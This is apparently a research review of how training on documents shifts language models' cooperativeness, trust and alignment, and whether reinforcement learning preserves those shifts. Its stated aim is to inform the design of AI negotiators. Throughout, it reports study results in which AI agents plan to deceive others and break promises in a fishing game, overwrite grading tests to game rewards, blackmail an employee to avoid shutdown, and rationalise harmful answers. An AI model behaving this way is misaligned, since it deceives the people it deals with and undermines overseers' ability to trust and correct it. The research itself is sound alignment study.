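The fishing simulation GovSim is closer to bargaining because its players talk, make promises and see whether others keep them. Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so 10 tons each is the most they can all take every month indefinitely.

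The document-trained models sometimes answered with article-like text, so Kumar and colleagues first used 100 steps of reinforcement learning to train every Qwen model, including the original, to call software tools correctly. This reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

Five copies of the original model sustained the lake for the full 12 months in all five runs. When an antisocial model replaced one of them, none of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months, and they survived 3.7 months on average. In the first month, the replacement took an average of 23.3 tons, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes for that month contained a plan to mislead the others, and its next catch exceeded its latest promise on 32 of 39 occasions. In one run, it settled on 12 tons when the agreed limit was 10, because such a small excess could be "easily explained away".

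In another run, the antisocial agent took 25 tons. When the others objected, it proposed a limit of 15 tons each, and they agreed, although the lake would hold only 70 tons the next month and five catches of 15 would empty it. The agent then took 24 tons. The original models were evidently easy to talk into a bad deal, so an agent's success against them is weak evidence of how it would do against a careful counterpart.

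The documents described exploitative users, yet the model itself became exploitative. Fear of exploitation could explain this. In one set of private notes, the agent justified taking more than its share by reasoning that the other fishermen were probably deceiving it too. Alternatively, the model may have imitated the users in the documents, treating their behavior as a guide to how anyone behaves, itself included. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either would make a negotiator tougher, but imitation is more likely to produce one that lies about its reservation value.

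A single prosocial agent among four originals did little harm, and 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. Groups of five prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs and survived 9.3 months on average. The model trained on documents about helpful people was worse than the original at sharing a lake with copies of itself, though the remaining format failures may explain some of this. Negotiation, which includes persuasion, disagreement and attempts at consensus, made up 79.0% of discussion turns among the originals, 35.7% among prosocial agents and 11.4% among antisocial ones. A language model assigned these labels, and longer runs count for more in the totals, so only the large differences deserve much confidence.

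OLMo managed the lake badly even before training, lasting the year in only three of five runs. After training, all 15 groups made up entirely of prosocial agents collapsed. When only one agent per group was replaced, prosocial replacements still did better than antisocial ones, with 7 of 15 groups lasting the year compared with none.

### Other explanations

Documents about exploitative users also tend to portray an AI assistant that goes along with them, so the model might be imitating that assistant. Kumar and colleagues therefore generated a second antisocial corpus, using instructions and filters to suppress descriptions of the assistant's conduct, though a few slipped through. The resulting model endorsed the antisocial claims every time and ruined the lake just as reliably. But it gave a person $9.39 in the dictator game, compared with $3.02 from the first antisocial model, and sent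 $7.25 rather than $3.66 to an AI user with a generous record. Both corpora make the same claim about people, so details that an experimenter might think incidental can change how much a model gives by several dollars out of ten.

They also trained a model on text released by other researchers about misaligned AI systems. It endorsed the antisocial claims only 7.8% of the time, and 5 of its 15 mixed groups lasted the year. None of its 102 private decisions at the lake contained a plan to mislead, compared with 38 of 56 for the antisocial model, though it made false statements about its own conduct in 9 of the 15 runs. This is good evidence that the two kinds of text have different effects, but weaker evidence about which is more dangerous, because this model had hardly become misaligned. It scored 85 out of 100 on a general alignment test, about the same as the original model, while the antisocial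 model scored 23.

The antisocial documents are also gloomy, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether tone alone was responsible for their effect. They wrote paired stories in which chance helps or harms someone, such as a late frost that spares a vineyard or kills every bud. A model trained on the stories of misfortune became less willing to send money, but it did not adopt the antisocial beliefs or suspect users of bad intentions. The researchers trained each control with one seed, and neither produced usable results at the lake.

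It remains unclear what changed inside the models. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled the amount a Llama model sent in a trust game by pushing it along a single internal direction. Kumar and colleagues found that, at realistic strengths, directions associated with personas moved transfers by at most $0.24 and a direction associated with negative emotion moved them by at most $0.13. Limiting how far the models could drift from their usual assistant character widened the gap between the prosocial and antisocial models from $1.77 to $2.26.

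### Side effects

The antisocial documents changed how the model judged people's intentions as well as how much it transferred. The antisocial model saw bad intentions behind 78% of benign requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. It also responded less to evidence. When a request could serve good or bad ends, the prosocial, self-advancing and task-instrumental models were more suspicious of users with a history of exploitative requests, but the antisocial model was suspicious of nearly everyone.

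The suspicious model was no safer than the original. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help), its help with malicious requests rose from the original's 0.03 to 0.27, while its help with benign ones fell from 0.87 to 0.79. On a test of Machiavellianism, it chose the manipulative answer 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original.

Document training of every kind also had other drawbacks. All four Qwen models did worse than the original at following precise instructions and on a test of truthfulness, though their arithmetic stayed about as good. Some of the training text also leaked into their behaviour. In one all-antisocial group, the conversation about fish broke off into an analysis of why a user might want a summary of a document's key findings. An agent that did this while negotiating a sale would probably lose the sale.

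### From sending money to dividing a surplus

In the trust game, each dollar sent creates two dollars of gain, and the other player then decides how to divide the proceeds. Kumar and colleagues tested models only as senders, so they measured how much surplus a model was willing to create at its own risk. The other player's decision about how much to return would have been closer to a bargaining split. The dictator game does involve a division, but its total grows with the gift, so a model might give more to increase the total without favouring the other player.

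Neither game lets players exchange offers or reject them, so the results can't show whether a distrustful model would concede more slowly or walk away sooner. The lake doesn't provide a concession rate either, because its agents agree on limits that nobody enforces.

The prosocial and antisocial models differed modestly across the trust scenarios, by about $1.7 out of $10. Zhang and colleagues got a larger change by describing the decision-maker as selfish in the prompt. But the documents produced a difference without any instruction in the prompt, as a change of default requires.

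The two main corpora also describe people at the extremes, whereas the typical buyer or seller is neither especially generous nor dishonest. The self-advancing corpus, in which people pursue their own goals and respect other people's rights, describes ordinary commerce better, and the model trained on it attributed bad intentions to at most 2% of benign requests. Its results in the trust game would have been the most informative, but Kumar and colleagues compared only the prosocial, antisocial and original Qwen models there. The documents were also about the assistant's users. In a negotiation the user is the client, and an agent should not learn to suspect its own client. Documents for bargaining would have to describe counterparties, or the usual terms of deals.

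Both Qwen3-32B and OLMo had finished post-training before they were trained on these documents. The only later training was the tool practice before the lake, which had nothing to do with sharing or trust. A separate comparison of OLMo checkpoints suggests that fuller post-training can change such beliefs by itself. An early version, with just enough chat training to answer, described people as mainly wanting to get tasks done, while the final assistant described them as mainly wanting to advance their own goals.

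## Filtering and upweighting tested by training models from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so they could also test filtering, whereas Kumar and colleagues added documents to finished assistants. They suspected that models misbehave partly because so much writing about AI describes it misbehaving, so they varied the text about AI in the training data. The same design could show whether models' bargaining defaults come from what people write about bargaining.

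### The models and the test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. Because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, Tice and colleagues could do only one per condition. For the baseline, they reused a pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier project on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data.

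Tice and colleagues filtered with a blocklist. It removed any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any document that had both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, so they accepted many false alarms. For example, it discarded a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking.

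The test has 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The second option is misaligned, meaning it serves the AI at the expense of the people it works for. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety.

For each of the 2,671 questions from the essays and podcasts, Tice and colleagues generated documents about an AI in a similar situation, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. On average, the AI took the aligned option in 2,815 documents per question and the misaligned option in 2,780. They trained one model on the unfiltered text plus the aligned documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens, and another on the unfiltered text plus the misaligned documents. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching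 documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations described.

Some other models were trained on the documents only during midtraining, and others only in an extra billion tokens afterwards. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
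|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned text throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned text in the extra billion tokens | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Aligned text throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Aligned text in the extra billion tokens | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

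Among the base models, adding aligned text throughout training lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the matched questions, and filtering lowered them by 14. Adding misaligned text throughout training raised them by only 6 points on the matched questions and did not raise them on the held-out questions.

The baseline's 45% is hard to interpret. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always chose the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its score may therefore reflect inconsistent answering as much as misalignment, and some of the filtered model's advantage could come from answering more consistently. The aligned-text results are too far from 50% to be explained by differences in consistency.

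### What survived later training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 270,000 pairs of answers. DPO trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. After post-training, the filtered model's advantage over the baseline shrank from 14 points to 4, and the advantage of the model with aligned text throughout shrank from 36 points to 22. With other system prompts, the advantage was 6–10 points for filtering and 24–29 for aligned text.

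This post-training was a mild test of durability. It included no reinforcement learning, which OpenAI later added in a test of the same documents. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for something harmful, so they did little to change whether an AI deceives its developers. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with aligned text got slightly worse in post-training, from 9% to 13%.

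A small amount of contrary training data can undo the effect of documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign work to ships' crews under a charter that ignores price. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Ordinary post-training data probably contain some conversations about prices, which might unintentionally counteract documents about bargaining in the same way.

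Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same as after post-training. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four main models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned text. If bargaining works the same way, a default set by documents might survive further training on code but not training on high-pressure sales tactics.

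The model with misaligned text throughout was the worst of the four main base models, yet after post-training it chose the misaligned option 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that unwanted text early in training can make the behaviour easier to correct later. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the abusive forum 4chan to the pretraining data of one-billion-parameter models. With 10% toxic data, the base model scored 50 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41 for the model without 4chan data. After DPO, the scores were 27 and 39 respectively. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 38 and 39. Li and colleagues argue that a model with more exposure to toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which gives later training a clearer target.

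That explanation only partly fits. The misaligned model began to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Models that received the misaligned text late didn't become easier to correct, and remained about 10 points worse than the baseline. With one run per condition, the result could also be chance. Still, a developer who upweights tough haggling could end up with a tougher base model but a softer assistant, and would discover this only by measuring the split after post-training.

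### How late the text can come

Adding aligned text only during midtraining gave the base model the full benefit. It chose the misaligned option 6% of the time, compared with 9% when the text was present throughout training. After post-training, the model kept only about half of the benefit without a system prompt, and about four-fifths when the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Adding the documents in the last billion tokens worked better, preserving at least nine-tenths of the benefit under all four system prompts. Both late methods used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth of what the full run used.

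An experiment that adds documents about bargaining can therefore start from an existing base model, at far lower cost than a test of filtering.

The aligned text slightly reduced the models' ability. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the text was present throughout training, and to 47% when it came late. The filtered model scored 48%. Some individual scores changed more. On a test of physical common sense, for example, the score fell from 66% to 55% for the model with aligned text throughout. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so they could not show how much such scores vary by chance. Their base models hardly differed on a test of broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, so the documents seem to have changed a fairly narrow set of behaviours.

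### Why adding text beat removing it

The added documents gave the model thousands of examples of what to do in each situation, while filtering only removed bad examples. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had encountered almost nothing about AIs in such situations. The filtered model's answers on the personality tests were closer to random, as one would expect of a model that had learned little about how AIs behave.

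Combining filtering and upweighting added little. With aligned text included throughout training, the base model scored 4% when the rest of the data was filtered and 9% when it was not. After post-training, the filtered version scored 16% and the unfiltered version 13%, so filtering no longer helped. Once a model has seen plenty of examples of the wanted behaviour, examples of unwanted behaviour seem to matter much less.

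The comparison gives adding text an advantage, though, because the added documents closely matched the test while the blocklist covered everything about AI. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories were far less effective than the documents about specific dilemmas. Too much of their text may have been plot and scenery, or their low-stakes settings may have been too remote from the questions. Documents about bargaining would probably have to describe actual offers and refusals rather than just generous characters.

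The documents may even have to include demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested two charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked cases under the two rules with an equal amount of description.

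### Finding negotiation text

A blocklist suits AI as a subject because writing about AI has its own vocabulary, whereas negotiation has hardly any. Novels, news reports on wage disputes, histories of border talks and forum posts about used-car prices all describe bargaining with words like "offer", "price" and "deal", which are also common on shop pages and in job advertisements. Blocking those words would remove a large part of the web, but blocking only "haggling" and "counteroffer" would miss a market scene in which the buyer says forty and the stallholder says sixty.

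*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that keyword lists can remove particular facts or events, but removing abstract concepts or viewpoints requires a model-based filter. Such a filter also keeps more harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of base-model training. Using a classifier to recheck the documents the list had flagged reduced this to 4.96%.

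A filter can also remove parts of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering worked better because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, as a haggling scene might in a novel. It would also be the better tool for negotiation, provided someone could define which tokens count as negotiation. In a report on a wage dispute, those might be only the two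 sides' figures, or also the threats, the excuses and the reporter's view of who won.

Filtering on this scale may also make a model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models trained with enough computing power do best with no filter, and benefit even from text that developers would normally consider low-quality. Mohri studied filters for quality rather than subject, but a base model learns how people react to a series of offers from negotiation text, so removing it could produce an incompetent negotiator rather than a neutral one.

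### Removing a disposition

Rathi and Radford's result shows that filtering can remove knowledge, but a habit is harder to remove. A model can't supply a drug name it has never encountered, but it must still name a price when someone asks for one, even if it has never encountered haggling. It would have to improvise from what it had learned about fairness, money and politeness, and nobody could predict which way its split would move. Tice and colleagues' filtered model did move in the desired direction, but most of its advantage was gone after post-training.

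Two experiments on model-written text found that a model can learn a disposition from text even after everything that visibly expresses it has been removed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of software agents at work, some of which took harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the share of runs in which the model leaked confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When a filter first removed every harmful action from the records, the rate was still 24.6%. Fine-tuning on records that the generating model had written as harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%. Dixit used only one wording of the scenario, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

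*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) similarly reports that one model's fondness for particular animals passed to another through paraphrases of unrelated text. The second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Evidence for this kind of transmission comes mainly from pairs in which both models are the same.

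In both cases a model with the trait had written the text and may have left traces of it throughout. Web pages about negotiation have many authors with no common disposition, so these results provide little evidence about filtering them. The results are more relevant to synthetic documents, because a generator that tends to concede quickly might pass on that habit even when writing about agents who hold firm. The choice of generator made a difference in Dixit's experiment, where harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to less leaking (11.0%) than those from Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.5%).

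### Upweighting what people have written

Upweighting can work with a much less thorough search than filtering, which requires finding nearly all the negotiation text. Upweighting requires only enough clear examples to repeat, and missing the rest does little harm.

Controlling the direction of the shift is harder. Tice and colleagues added new documents that all favoured one choice, so their results don't show what repeating existing text would do. The 4chan experiment of Li and colleagues is closer, since it used human writing and made the base model more toxic. But negotiation text lacks 4chan's consistent character. Repeating all of it would give the model more examples of both tough and soft bargainers, which might improve its knowledge of bargaining without changing its split. An experimenter could select accounts in which the seller holds out, but calculating the split requires both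 sides' reservation values, which real negotiators usually keep to themselves. Synthetic documents avoid this problem because their author can state the values.

### From two options to many rounds

Tice and colleagues had their models choose between two written options in a single turn. A negotiator has to propose a number without a list to choose from, and do so again after the other side objects. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would need longer contexts and tool use, which are beyond models of this size.

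A bargaining version of their test might ask a seller whether to accept 74 or hold out for 80. Suppose the documents made a model hold out 91% of the time, as often as the base model with aligned text chose the aligned option. If each round were an independent choice, the model would hold out through a ten-round negotiation only 39% of the time. Real rounds aren't independent, because the model's earlier offers remain in its context and the other party keeps pressing. That could make the model either more likely to hold out or more likely to give in, and a single-turn test can't show which.

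Such a test doesn't measure the concession rate. A seller that gives up 5% of its bargaining room per round and one that gives up 15% would both choose "make a counter-offer" over "accept" and get the same score.

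## Whether document training survives reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but developers usually add reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards, and users would never see a bargaining default that RL removes. Several groups have put document-trained models through RL. Their results look contradictory, partly because they used different rewards. Some rewards were unrelated to the documents, some favoured the same behaviour as the documents, and some favoured the opposite.

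RL probably doesn't make a model forget the documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two copies of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, only one of which was trained on certain documents before both went through identical post-training. About nine-tenths of the measurable trace of those documents remained after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two stages of RL. Such a trace shows that a model was trained on a text, but not how the text affects its behaviour. Still, the result suggests that when a habit taught by documents disappears, the model has learned to act differently and still has the information.

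### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues wrote documents about both how Claude behaves and which behaviour earns reward. The set where Claude reward hacks describes hacking as the most efficient way to earn reward, while the set where it never does describes following the user's intent as earning the most. Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

Hu and colleagues then gave copies of the model different kinds of further training. The lightest, formatting RL, rewarded only the layout of an answer, so it taught the model to respond to requests without otherwise changing its behaviour. The more realistic kinds were supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. They applied this RL directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first, to isolate the effect of RL.

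The documents' effects were clear after formatting RL. The model trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude was more deceptive and more often gave political answers that matched the user's stated views. On programming problems with a known flaw in the grading code, it tried to overwrite the test 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without the documents. Documents about a Claude that does not reward hack made the model less likely to reward hack or match the user's political views.

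The realistic kinds of post-training removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero, and the extra deception disappeared except in one version of RL, where 1.5% of responses still showed deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1% without the documents. Milder effects lasted longer. Documents about a Claude that never reward hacks still lowered the rate of hacking after RL, but made no difference after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think RL preserved more because it trains a model on its own outputs, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on outputs from another source. They expect using both in sequence, as in a real product, to remove more than either alone.

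In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning hid the documents' effect without removing it. After fine-tuning, all the models reasoned very little about how to earn reward. Hu and colleagues then ran RL with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, but the one trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Documents about hard bargaining might similarly seem to have no effect on a finished assistant, then influence what it learns when a developer trains it to sell.

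### RL on mathematics and code

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a larger model on Tice and colleagues' documents and added RL. The base model was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage.

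All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or added to the documents' effect. The copies scored equally well on tests of science and programming.

After RL, the copies still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions the documents were based on, with the aligned copy best and the misaligned copy worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three copies scored much higher than that paper's models. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less closely related to the documents.

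The order did not hold on OpenAI's seven chat tests. These included tests of compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on five of the tests. The aligned copy did better on blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on the test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy without documents on every chat test. On agentic tests, which gave the models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

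OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind made alignment failures more salient, and that this helped the model learn good behaviour during RL. Hu and colleagues saw a similar but small effect in their largest model. Documents about a Claude that never reward hacks raised the rate of reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, because some of them discuss how to maximise reward. Documents about firm sellers and accommodating ones might likewise both make a model reason more about price, and so move its split in the same direction.

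OpenAI's summary attributes the fading of the effect to reasoning post-training. But the effect survived that same training on the questions closest to the documents, so it must have faded elsewhere at least partly because those questions were less similar to the documents. RL by itself also raised scores on every chat test except blackmail as it went on, although the rewards covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning.

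### RL that rewards harmless behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* a more lasting effect from documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Some imitate web text that discusses the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Others are stories about AIs that follow it. The generating model was told to use a range of tones, including critical ones, but not to include any example of Claude misbehaving.

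The main test was a scenario in which an AI with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down, and that the employee responsible is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 65% of the time without the documents, and 19% of the time with the best mixture of documents and stories. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution does not mention such scenarios. Larger collections lowered the rate more, and it was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size tested.

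Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format mattered. They turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content, then trained separate models on the two formats. The document-trained models had better recall of the constitution and produced fewer false details about it. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, they did only slightly better.

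They propose that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents and learns from conversations how to use it. A conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. They did not test this explanation, but the result suggests using documents to teach a model facts about bargaining, such as how AI agents usually divide a surplus. The result is weaker evidence that documents are better than conversations for training bargaining behaviour.

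To test whether the effect of document training persists, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic chat and agentic training, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three were trained first on the constitution documents, and then each on a different dataset, either the same generic data, examples of harmless conduct, or questions and answers about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout RL, and they conclude that combining documents with RL works better than RL alone.

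This RL, as they point out, was the kind most likely to reduce blackmail anyway, so it did not work against the documents' effect. They do not claim that such documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that.

### Why the laboratories disagree

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional AIs choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it |
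| Largest amount | 340 million tokens | 350 million tokens |
| Training before RL | Supervised fine-tuning for reasoning, with no safety examples | Generic chat and agentic data, or examples about harmlessness or values |
| What RL rewarded | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning | Harmless behaviour |
| Comparison models | No documents, and documents with the opposite message | No documents |

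The amount of text was nearly the same, so it explains little. The last row may matter most. OpenAI's aligned copy did better on several chat tests than the copy that had no documents, but comparing it with the copy that had misaligned documents showed that much of this benefit did not depend on the documents' message. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model on documents about a badly behaved Claude, so some of their improvement could also come from salience. They do have some evidence that content mattered, because models with better knowledge of the constitution also blackmailed less.

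OpenAI tested the effect of distance from the documents by giving the same three copies tests that were progressively less similar to the training text. But distance can't account for the whole disagreement, since the constitution documents were also far from the blackmail scenario. The two laboratories also partly agree on blackmail, the test that produced Anthropic's best-known figure. OpenAI used an adapted version of the same published scenario, and both of its document-trained copies did substantially better than the one trained without documents.

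The reasons in Anthropic's documents may not explain its success, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI avoided the other option. Kutasov and colleagues did find that reasons mattered in chat examples. When they trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant passes up a chance to misbehave, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

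In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether rules survive RL better when a constitution gives reasons for them. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. After RL that rewarded breaking the rules, models trained on the three constitutions behaved much alike. The experiment did not cover neutral or favourable rewards, under which reasons may still help.

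Whether document training survives RL could also depend on whom the documents describe. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of Anthropic's scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude, so a model may not apply documents about other AIs to itself. Anthropic's documents often discuss Claude by name, while OpenAI's describe fictional AIs. Neither laboratory trained one model on documents about itself and another on otherwise identical documents about other AIs, then gave both the same RL.

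The training between the documents and RL seems a less likely cause, because Anthropic's improvement persisted even when that training was generic. The reward is therefore the most plausible explanation, though it is untested. A direct test would pair each laboratory's documents with each kind of RL.

### Rewards that oppose the documents

Khursheed and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which RL rewards what the documents discourage. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow their constitutions, using documents, then example conversations, then RL scored by a judge. The constitutions covered avoiding harm, honesty and not gaming evaluations, plus two preferences the original model lacked, for certain cheeses and for America. Because all three stages taught the same rules, we can't tell how much the documents contributed, but a model trained on documents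 alone would probably have resisted the opposing RL less.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65%. A model taught the constitution without its rule against harm resisted about as well, so the resistance didn't come from that rule.

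A second experiment used programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on these tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on dissimilar written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. But the preference for America often weakened under both kinds of RL, even though neither rewarded the model for abandoning it.

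In 92% of their harmful answers to the rewritten requests, the constitution-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same RL, the original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A negotiator trained first on fair dealing and then for profit might likewise keep endorsing fairness but find a reason to make an exception for each customer.

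RL can weaken a habit even when the reward does not penalize it. Baines and colleagues repeated their ship-dispatch experiment with RL, again using only cases where the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so following the charter and minimizing cost both earned full reward. With supervised fine-tuning on such cases, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34%. With RL and no reasoning before the answer, the increase was only 8%, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew when the charter and cost later conflicted. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

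This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that RL preserves more than supervised fine-tuning does. The task may explain the difference, because comparing prices is a much easier way to earn reward than applying a charter with several rules. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

Documents might limit where a rewarded behaviour appears, rather than making the model resist the reward. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that behave unsafely for research purposes in a "quarantine mode" and normally outside it. They then used RL to reward the model for giving dangerous advice while its system prompt placed it in quarantine mode.

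Without such documents or any special prompt, the same reward made a model misbehave almost everywhere. With documents covering three kinds of misbehaviour, the model behaved well outside quarantine mode in every run. When the documents covered only one of the three, the misbehaviour spread outside the mode in at least one run for each kind. When the reward also covered formatting instructions, adding such instructions to a question brought back some of the misbehaviour outside the mode.

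Documents that merely excuse a behaviour seem to have less effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment with about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent Llama 3.3 70B from becoming misaligned more broadly once it learned to hack.

### Predictions for bargaining

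None of these experiments involved bargaining, so what follows is inference. It uses the formula that Shapira and colleagues cite, in which documents set the odds and RL multiplies them by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a base model is equally likely to open firmly or softly, and documents about accommodating sellers lower the odds of a firm opening to 1:3. The table shows how three kinds of reward would then change those odds, using invented factors.

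| What RL rewards | Effect on the odds of a firm opening | Firm openings without documents | Firm openings with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Unchanged | 50% | 25% |
| Profit from negotiation | Multiplied by 30 | 97% | 91% |
| Fair dealing | Divided by 5 | 17% | 6% |

RL that rewards profit acts directly on the bargaining default, so documents that favour the other side should have little visible effect afterwards. The formula may overstate even that effect, because it implies that a ratio between two models' odds should last. In the harmful-request experiment of Khursheed and colleagues, the original model's odds of a harmful answer were about three times those of the constitution-trained models after 60 steps, but the difference had nearly disappeared after 120. Documents may therefore delay the effect of a profit reward without reducing it much in the end. A developer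 could instead confine profit-seeking to a labelled sales mode, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous advice, but a buyer's phrasing might then trigger profit-seeking outside that mode.

RL on coding should leave the default closer to where the documents put it, but may still shift it. The constitution-trained models lost some of their preference for America under unrelated rewards. RL on hard problems also tends to lengthen a model's reasoning, and most of the reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested gave away less money than their non-reasoning counterparts. A developer might therefore see the split change after coding RL and wrongly conclude that the documents' effect had worn off.

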